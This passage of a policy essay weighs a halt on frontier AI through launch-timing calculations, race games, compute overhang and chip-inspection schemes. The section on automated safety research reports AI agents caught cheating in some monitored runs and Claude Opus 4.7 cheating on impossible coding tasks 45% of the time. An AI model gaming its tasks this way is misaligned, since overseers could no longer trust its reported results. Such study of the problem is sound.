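Delay looks much less harmful when future generations are counted, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Counting one future generation as large as today's halves every figure in the table.

Doubt about the promised cures also reduces the expected harm from delay. New treatments need clinical trials, factories and clinics, which better AI would not provide immediately. If there is only a one-in-five chance that AI will prevent a tenth of deaths, the break-even point for a one-year halt is about 0.015 percentage points. The draft treaty would also leave existing models and narrow medical tools in use, so the calculation should count only the deaths that those could not prevent. However, the calculation leaves out every benefit except survival, and people in poor countries may care at least as much about income as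 about new drugs.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of AI a respectable subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so his recent case against long delays has attracted attention. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill him anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe either.

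His simplest sum assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a chance x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

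Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
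| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. Fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary, while extremely slow research usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens some of the waits, because it gives less weight to the centuries of life that AI might add.

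However, the table exaggerates the harm of a short wait. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. About 0.76% of people actually die each year, since most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points. With Bostrom's death rate, deaths during that year offset about two points, so the best wait is only eight months. With the actual death rate, they offset about 0.6 points, and in a rough recalculation the best wait is about ten years.

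Even with the correction, waiting is not always better. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by only half a percentage point. That is still less than the loss from the delay, so launching at once remains the best choice.

These results count only the interests of people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not defend that limit as correct or endorse it all things considered. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely. From that point of view, individual deaths during the wait hardly matter, and the main risk of waiting is that something else might wipe out humanity first.

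Binder (2021) analysed that trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In the model, humanity should wait to launch AGI for as long as a year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than the yearly risk from everything else. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and the risk from AI starts at 5% and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait is about 16 years. People who cared only about their own survival would launch immediately. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, as it can be when other dangers are large or safety research is slow.

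Bostrom's calculation rests on the interests of people alive now, so anyone who justifies safety spending by those interests should take it seriously. Those interests also conflict, since a dying man of 80 may gain from an early launch that a healthy woman of 20 ought to oppose. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner.

He advises moving quickly towards AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the real system and get its help. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner. But he assumed these rates of progress rather than measuring them. The plan also needs a developer that recognises AGI when it has built it, can contain the system during the pause, and is willing to stop when it has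 the most to lose by doing so.

### What economists would accept for faster growth

Before his paper on safety spending, Jones studied the choice between growth and survival in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He imagines a planner who can use AI to speed up growth but faces a constant risk of extinction each year, and who must decide when to stop.

Suppose, in such a model, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If people value a year of life as much as six years of consumption, the yearly risk is as bad for them as losing 6% of a year's consumption, so the 10% growth is worth the risk. As they get richer, they value further consumption less relative to staying alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the risk then cancels out the benefit of the growth.

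How soon this happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and the planner in the example runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, accepting a risk of about 4%.

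Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a single gamble in which AI takes over all important decisions and either kills everyone at once or makes the economy grow by 30% a year. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) If people stay in charge instead, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the main case, which uses a risk aversion of 1.5 and discounts future satisfaction by 3% a year, a planner accepts the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. That limit is about 45% at a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% at 2.

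The limit is so sensitive because satisfaction has a ceiling whenever risk aversion is above 1. At 1.5, going from $50,000 a year to unlimited wealth adds only as much satisfaction as going from $12,500 to $50,000. Someone who already lives comfortably would therefore gain little from even spectacular growth, but would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

But the 0.28% figure also depends on an extreme assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner treat death as equivalent to living at a bare subsistence level, and their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. At 2, it is worth about 47,000. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as in the example above, the same model gives much higher limits:

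| Risk aversion | Published limit | Limit if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

A legislator should therefore not cite 0.28% as the highest risk that can be justified on economic grounds. But the higher limits don't justify building AI either, because they assume that growth jumps to 30% a year. With growth of 5%, the 16% limit falls to about 7%, close to the surveyed researchers' median estimate of the risk.

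Jones found that if AI also lengthens life, the planner would tolerate a much higher risk, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra money, and years of life are also what extinction would take away. A person with 40 years left who could gain 20 more breaks even at Bostrom's limit of 33%, however little he cares about getting richer. Growiec and Prettner agree that saving lives would strengthen the case for building AI, but they mainly consider whether AI could prevent extinction from other causes, which they think is too unlikely to matter much.

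Bostrom's 97% and the economists' 0.28% measure different things, because he counts years of life while they count consumption and leave out individual deaths. Most people would probably reject his figure even if they believed in the cure, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom makes some allowance for this, which lengthens his waiting times only a little. A voter who doubts that AI will soon cure ageing has much less reason to accept a large risk, since more wealth alone is a poor reason to gamble with everyone's life.

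### Whether safety research needs newer models

In September 2023, a few months after the open letter, the Effective Altruism Forum held an online debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued in her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment researchers need feedback from experiments on real systems, and that a pause would leave them speculating about systems they could not study.

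An Anthropic study published in August 2026 supports part of this claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in other models, including flattering users, stating falsehoods under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, devised a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores, and tried again. It could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers threw out methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved results on a test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models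 up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. The agents also needed monitoring, since Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored and excluded those runs.

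The models of early 2023 almost certainly could not have done this work, so a halt at the time of the open letter would have deprived safety research of a useful tool. Opus 4.8 already exists, so a halt now would not have that effect as long as it left existing models in use. The models that the agents corrected had only about two to seven billion parameters, and one of the half-hour training runs used roughly a ten-thousandth of the computing that the draft treaty would allow without permission. Researchers could therefore repeat the exercise on many other faults without training a new frontier model.

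All ten faults already had public tests that showed whether a method worked. Nobody has such a test for the question that matters most, which is how a much more capable model would behave when it had a real opportunity to do harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI researchers could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment of such a model, even if they were not trying to deceive anyone. (Bowkis and his colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute.)

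One reason is that training rewards AI systems for research that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones judges miss. Another is that copies of one model share blind spots. If ten independent safety checks each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the checks all depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues also cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible programming tasks, tried to cheat 45% of the time.

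More capable models can therefore speed up the kind of safety research that people know how to check, but people still have to work out how to check the rest. Much of that work is theoretical, or uses models that researchers already have.

Belrose's point still affects how much a halt would help. If safety research goes half as fast without new models, a two-year halt gives researchers one normal year's worth of extra knowledge before the next generation arrives. That helps, but it takes two years' delay to achieve. The slower the research, the less researchers learn from the same delay, and if research stopped altogether, the halt would do little except postpone the danger. It would make the next generation more dangerous only if something else built up while it lasted.

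### What builds up during a halt

Belrose also argued that a pause would make a sudden leap in AI capabilities more likely. If a halt stops companies from training larger models but not from buying chips or improving their methods, they can train a far more capable model once the halt ends. Researchers call this unused potential a compute overhang. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already used the idea in February 2023 to argue for reaching AGI sooner.

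Suppose that during a two-year halt, chips become 30% faster each year, the top of the range that Growiec and Prettner give for hardware growth, and companies double the number of chips they own each year. Better methods also cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Over the two years, faster chips would multiply effective computing power by 1.7, additional chips by 4, and better methods by 9. The first training run after the halt would then have about 61 times the effective computing power of the last one before it.

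Without a halt, developers would have got just as far in the same two years, but in steps of about eightfold a year. People would have had a chance to find out what the intermediate models could do and repair the damage they caused. After the halt, the first new model could make the whole two-year jump before people had that chance. By outside estimates, the raw computing used in training grew about 65-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which is similar to the two-year total.

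The jump would be much smaller if the halt also covered chips and research:

| What happens during a two-year halt | Increase when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chips and methods both improve as before | 61 times |
| Nobody makes more training chips, but methods improve as before | 9 times |
| Nobody makes more training chips, and methods improve half as fast | 3 times |
| Nobody makes more training chips, and methods stand still | None |

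Tracking chips is not enough to achieve this. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor new chips as factories produce them, and would let people run existing models on them. Unless the treaty also limited production, the number of chips would keep growing, and any suitable for training would be available when the halt ended. The hardwired pause would avoid this problem because factories would stop making training chips.

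Even the first row of the table may be too pessimistic. Companies would have less reason to buy training chips during a halt, though they would still want chips to serve customers. Methods would probably improve more slowly because developers could not test them on the largest models. Governments could also end the halt in stages, starting with a computing limit low enough to allow for better methods and raising it each year. The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a badly designed halt, particularly one that restricts only the size of training runs and then lifts the limit all at once. It is a much weaker objection to a halt that restricts chip production and ends gradually.

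Bostrom also worries that a halt might never end. He compares it to a swimmer who means to go in but finds the water too cold each time he reaches the edge. The people in charge of lifting a halt could likewise decide every year that next year would be better. Even if each of them acted sensibly, they might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, while older and sicker people died. The harm from delay would keep growing, but once the safety research was finished, each further year would make people hardly any safer.

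### What scientists would have to give up

A limit on large training runs would restrict what a few dozen companies and laboratories may build, and would hardly affect a mathematician working on a laptop. A ban on research into better training methods would go much further, because it would restrict what people may investigate and tell one another. The mathematician could break it by publishing a faster algorithm, even if she had no interest in superintelligence.

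Scher and colleagues say their research ban might expand over time. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers. Much of the research the ban targets also has harmless uses. A method that trains a language model with a third of the computing might also reduce the computing needed to train a weather forecasting model, so someone would have to decide which papers lead towards superintelligence. Officials who made that decision for decades could easily favour friends or block critics.

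Other sciences accept limits, mostly on what researchers do. Doctors can't experiment on patients without consent, however much they might learn. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the danger. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous, and then replaced the halt with a review system. These are good precedents for a limit on training runs. Each halt covered a small part of its field and lasted no more than about three years.

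The closest precedent for restricting ideas is nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret, even if a private citizen works them out independently. The law is hard to enforce. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. AI methods would be even harder to keep secret, because thousands of people already know most of them and anyone with a few chips can test a new one. American courts might also object, since a federal judge ruled in a 1996 encryption case that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

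Scher and colleagues, who support the ban, accept that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI and America's lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the new powers would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more. They consider these drawbacks acceptable because they see superintelligence as uniquely dangerous.

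Someone who agrees with them about the danger could reasonably accept a research ban. A ban that lasts for decades is much harder to justify if the risk is a few per cent and there is real doubt about its timing. Without a research ban, though, better methods alone would produce an 81-fold increase after four years at the rate assumed above. A government that wants to let scientists study and publish freely should therefore keep any halt short, or be ready to lower the limit on training runs as methods improve.

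## Whether a halt could be made to hold

A halt that would benefit everyone could still collapse, because each country might do better by ignoring it. The objection is that if one country stops, its rival will carry on, overtake it before the halt ends, and build superintelligence first without taking any more care. The country that stopped would then have less power over the technology, and nobody would be safer.

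The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against the superintelligence statement of October 2025, warning that a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). As evidence, the institute cited the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

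The objection holds only if all of its steps are true. Falling behind would matter much less if being first brought only a brief advantage, and a rival's win would make the world safer if the rival took more care than the leader. Supporters of a halt can also make their case without showing that China is trustworthy. They need to show only that its leaders would rather stop than race if the United States stopped too, and that each side could check whether the other had stopped.

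### When a country gains by defecting

Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, model the choice as a game in which two countries each decide whether to race or pause. A country that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its AI, both get −C, where C measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with the prize. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and wins has none. If the countries are equally matched, racing against a paused rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

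Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, so C is 1. By the published formula, country A can then expect these payoffs:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| **A races** | 0.57 | 0.28 |

A gets more by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0.28 each, although both would prefer the 0.50 from a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation the race objection describes.

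Now suppose a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| **A races** | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Each country now does better by pausing unless the other races. Each would therefore pause if it trusted the other to do so, and neither would have a reason to break a halt that both expected to last. But a country that suspects the other of cheating will still race.

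For equal rivals, the first situation changes to the second when C reaches about 1.6. Once C passes about 8.9, a country does better by pausing even if its rival races. This threshold is so high because the racing rival will probably win, so pausing alone lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

A government that believed the 15% figure, and cared whether its people survived, would surely put C above 1.6. But these limits depend heavily on the assumptions:

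| Assumption | Pausing pays if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pausing pays whatever the rival does, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Racing brings the same speed but only a 5% risk | 6.8 | 32 |
| The winner's advantage is 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty about the technology is twice as great | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Unequal rivals are harder to bring to an agreement. If C is 2 and the leader would win 95% of the time when both sides behaved alike, the leader would pause even if the other country raced, because it would probably win anyway. The country behind would race even if the leader paused, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. It would join a pause only if C were above 3.9. An American offer to stop might therefore fail to persuade China even if both governments feared a catastrophe equally.

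### What the game leaves out

The game's assumptions strongly favor a pause. When both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without risk, and the payoff of 0.50 is each country's chance of being the one that does. In a real moratorium, neither country would build it for years, and perhaps never. If that delay halved the value of a joint pause, the limit of 1.6 would rise to 3.6. The game therefore models a choice between careful and reckless development more closely than a decision about whether to halt.

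Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. There are only two countries, and the race ends as soon as one wins. Each country moves once, knows who is ahead, and acts as if it had a single mind. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger, which would make a halt more likely. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI and the founding of safety institutes. President Trump has since revoked that order, and opinion polls are little guide to how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of losing the race. The paper shows that racing is not automatically in a country's interest,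 but it does not show that either government is close to preferring a halt.

### The race between companies

The companies that build the models have less reason to stop than governments do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for one commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Development at full speed takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's paper on computing power.

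Each extra month of delay reduces the danger by letting safety knowledge build up. If the three companies acted as one, they would accept another month whenever it lowered the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company that races would accept it only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this threshold. Another 0.5 arises because the company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 or so is the value of a better chance at the prize.

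| | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule sets the pace that suits them jointly | 69 months | 6% |

If one company adopts the slow pace alone, the others cut the share of their computing power they use for capabilities research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but this is only 27% of the improvement that the common rule brings. Competition also gets fiercer as the number of companies grows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 81% with four or five.

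The model cannot show that the prize is what drives real companies, because Gan set the strength of competition so that the modelled companies would race at the assumed speed. The result about a company acting alone is more useful, and it fits common sense.

The two papers model the harm from a catastrophe differently. A company in Gan's model loses only what it owns, so extinction is no worse for it than bankruptcy. In the game between countries, a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. This is a good reason to leave the decision to governments, which can also impose a common rule on every company in their territory. But no higher authority can impose one on the American and Chinese governments.

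### What a halt by one country would buy

American companies are ahead, so the race objection mainly concerns an American halt. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how soon China could catch up. All the open models that attracted wide discussion in the year to February 2026 came from Chinese companies, according to Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far such models trail the best closed ones:

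| Published | What Epoch AI compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Working out furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lags in the autumn are for narrower skills, so they don't show that China is falling further behind. The hacking estimate is close to the four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute found.

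Open models may be a fair guide to China's AI capabilities, since its companies do not appear to offer much better closed ones. In May, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, slightly below the 152 of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. The best American model scored 159. Companies in both countries may have stronger models that they have not released.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months would be nearly eight. But the analysis also notes that outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

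A halted leader could stay ahead for longer than the lag suggests, because a country that learns by copying has less to copy as it catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops. At the same ratio, a four-month lag would give the leader about eight months. Gan derived the 81% from a forecasting group's guess that catching up would take about a year, rather than measuring it. An American halt would therefore keep the United States ahead for between four months and a little over a year. Scher and colleagues estimate six months, and think a halt by the United States and China together, without enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years before another country caught up.

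The benefit of the extra months depends on what happens afterwards. In Gan's scenario, the leading country stops for 12 months, continues its safety research, and still finishes first. If its AI can then prevent the other country's AI from causing a catastrophe, the pause lowers the worldwide risk from 80% to 29%. If the other country carries on to the end, the risk falls only from 99% to 94%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on assuming that the winner can make its rival's AI harmless, an act the rival's government would probably regard as an attack.

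### What inspectors can see

A joint halt would last longer, provided each side could tell that the other was keeping to it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. The typical procedure has four steps.

1. **Declare existing chips.** Countries list their AI chips and move them to sites that inspectors monitor.
2. **Follow new chips.** Inspectors track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. One company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.
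3. **Check what the chips do.** Cameras and measurements of power and network traffic help to distinguish training a model from running one. A developer can also hand over the records of a training run, and inspectors can repeat parts of it to see whether they get the same result.
4. **Search for undeclared chips.** Intelligence agencies use satellite images, electricity records, building permits, sales records and whistleblowers.

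*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists the task of verifying that the results of model evaluations are authentic. This would matter most when countries wanted to end the halt, because a developer could give inspectors a safer model than the one it planned to use.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the checks on new chips and known sites could work with today's technology. If inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, they can cut its power, and if they lose track of new chips, governments can stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten don't assess politics or cost. A government might well refuse to shut down a data centre over an ambiguous reading if the country's banks depend on it.

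Finding hidden chips is the weak point in enforcing a halt. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could do better. Satellites can reliably find a data centre, mainly by its cooling equipment, if it draws more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like any other building.

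### What a country could hide

A secret site with 1,000 H100s would have a tenth as many chips as the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. At half their rated speed, the chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. But a training run over that limit is not necessarily dangerous. The same site would need more than four years to match the training of GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

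Better training methods would shorten that time. If they keep cutting the computing needed to a third of the previous year's amount, within three years the secret site could train a model as capable as GPT-5 in about eight weeks. Inspectors could safely ignore a site of this size at the start of the halt, but they would later have to find it.

A country could also divide a training run among many small sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. That run used only about a seventeenth of the computing that the draft treaty would allow. Slow connections between sites make larger runs harder to divide, but not impossible.

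Research is easier to hide than chips. A better training method may begin as a page of algebra, which satellites can't detect. Developers still need computing power to test whether a method works on large models, so monitoring chips would slow this research. But safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research, as Gan acknowledges in a paper on allocating computing power, so a halt that allowed safety research would make capabilities research easier to disguise.

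Baker (2023) was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluding that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would need secure ways to check chips without exposing what companies do with them, and a partial inspection system with the legal authority to expand quickly if leaders decided on a halt. Such a system is worth building even for a government that is undecided about a halt, because it takes years to develop and a crisis may leave only weeks.

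### Why an agreement gets weaker with time

*Agreements Have a Clock* shows how inspections could change the payoffs and why they might stop being enough. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and nobody responds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without inspections, this is another prisoner's dilemma.

If inspectors discover a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and the country that cheated gets only 1.0, the payoff from an open race. A 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 are together worth 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspections therefore don't have to be nearly perfect to deter cheating, but with a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times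 in three.

The longer the halt lasts, the less time inspectors have to find a secret programme. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while both countries' models stay as they are, so a programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. Finding it faster costs more, and each country will pay for inspections only while the agreement is still worth more to it than the payoff of 1.0 it would get from racing.

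| Months since the halt began | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

In this example the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. If both countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors verify this too, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, because a safer halt is worth more to both.

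Closely matched rivals have less time to react to a secret programme. If the country that is six months behind has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't rely on copying, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement is possible at the original cost of inspections. The short lag of open models is therefore only partly reassuring, because a smaller American lead would give the United States less reason to race alone but also less time to respond if China broke the agreement in secret.

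The dates are only illustrations, since Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections. The model is more reliable on the general point that two countries can obey a halt perfectly and still become less secure if their stocks of chips keep growing. In the model, stopping chip production would remove this problem, though better methods would still shorten the warning time. This is a strong reason to include a stop on chip production in any halt meant to last more than a year or two.

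The agreement also depends on a believable threat to start racing again. At Gan's assumed 75% risk, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival cheat than race too. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable. But at the original cost of inspections, the agreement is then worthwhile only until month 10.4. So people who think a race would almost certainly be fatal need a different punishment for cheats, such as trade sanctions, which the model leaves out.

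### The price of enforcement

The difficulty of inspection depends mostly on the size of the smallest group of chips it has to cover. If the world's 20.2 million frontier chips were kept in groups of 10,000, there would be about 2,000 sites, nearly all belonging to large companies or governments. In groups of 16, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, there would be about 1.26 million. Sixteen chips draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about as much as two home chargers for electric cars. To find groups this small, officials would need access to the electricity records and premises of universities, small businesses and perhaps private homes.

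Some of the proposed tools would do more than observe. The policies that Koopmanschap and Barten catalogue include remote off-switches for chips, licences that chips need to keep working, and monitoring of where AI researchers are employed. Whoever controlled the licences could turn off the computers of a hospital or an opposition newspaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could use verification methods for harmful ends, and that publishing research on them could help evaders.

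Enforcement would also concentrate international power in the United States and China, because the draft treaty would give each a veto. Scher and colleagues suggest sanctions and visa bans against a country that refused to comply, and would have the coalition disrupt dangerous development if necessary. Military force may not end a country's programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq built up a secret nuclear weapons programme. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so force is a realistic threat only against weaker countries.

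However, unrestrained development could concentrate power even more. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A company or government with superintelligence might not need them. Scher and colleagues also warn that AI could make mass surveillance and propaganda more effective.

Whether a halt would concentrate power less than superintelligence controlled by a handful of companies depends on what the halt covers. Governments would have the new inspection powers from the first day, whereas superintelligence may never arrive. If the halt covered only a few thousand large data centres, inspections would be about as intrusive as those that banks and nuclear power stations already accept, and courts could supervise them. That is a modest intrusion to accept to prevent a handful of companies from gaining such power. If inspectors had to search for groups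 of 16 chips and question scientists about their ideas for decades, the halt could create much of the unchecked power it was supposed to prevent.

### Two halts in biology

Neither of the two halts in biology mentioned earlier needed inspectors or threats of force. The first began in July 1974, when Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists wrote a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA combined from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

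The second was the US government's pause, in October 2014, on funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals through the air. It followed a 2011 outcry over experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, and several safety lapses at American government laboratories earlier in 2014.

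| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Gain-of-function, 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two kinds of experiment | New federal funding for certain work on three kinds of virus |
| Whom it bound | Nobody by law. The letter addressed all scientists, though few laboratories could yet do the work | 21 federally funded projects, ten of which the National Institutes of Health later exempted |
| How it ended | A conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on precautions, and federal guidelines followed in June 1976 | A review process for risky proposals replaced it in December 2017 |
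| What it changed | Laboratories adopted levels of containment matched to the danger, and local safety committees | A federal panel had to examine the riskiest projects before they received money |

As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the 1974 request. They gave up little by doing so, since most of the work could resume after about seven months. Later tests suggested that the danger was much smaller than they had feared. In one, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA became far less infectious. Bacteria were already producing human insulin when the government began to relax its guidelines in 1979.

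The gain-of-function pause did not settle the dispute. The new panel soon approved two influenza projects of the kind that had caused the outcry, and critics complained that it reviewed very few proposals. In May 2025, after years of argument about whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory, President Trump ordered another halt. He ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended funding for such work in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. By July the National Institutes of Health had moved to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, because a vague definition again covered research that many scientists considered safe.

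Neither halt applied to everyone. The American pause did not cover privately funded work or other governments' laboratories, and the 1976 guidelines were mandatory only for federally funded scientists.

### How AI differs

AI is in one way easier to halt than recombinant DNA research was in 1974. A biologist then could join pieces of DNA at an ordinary laboratory bench, and satellites could not have detected the work. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs thousands of chips that very few factories can make. Governments could therefore enforce a limit on the largest training runs much better than anyone could have enforced the moratorium that Berg's letter called for.

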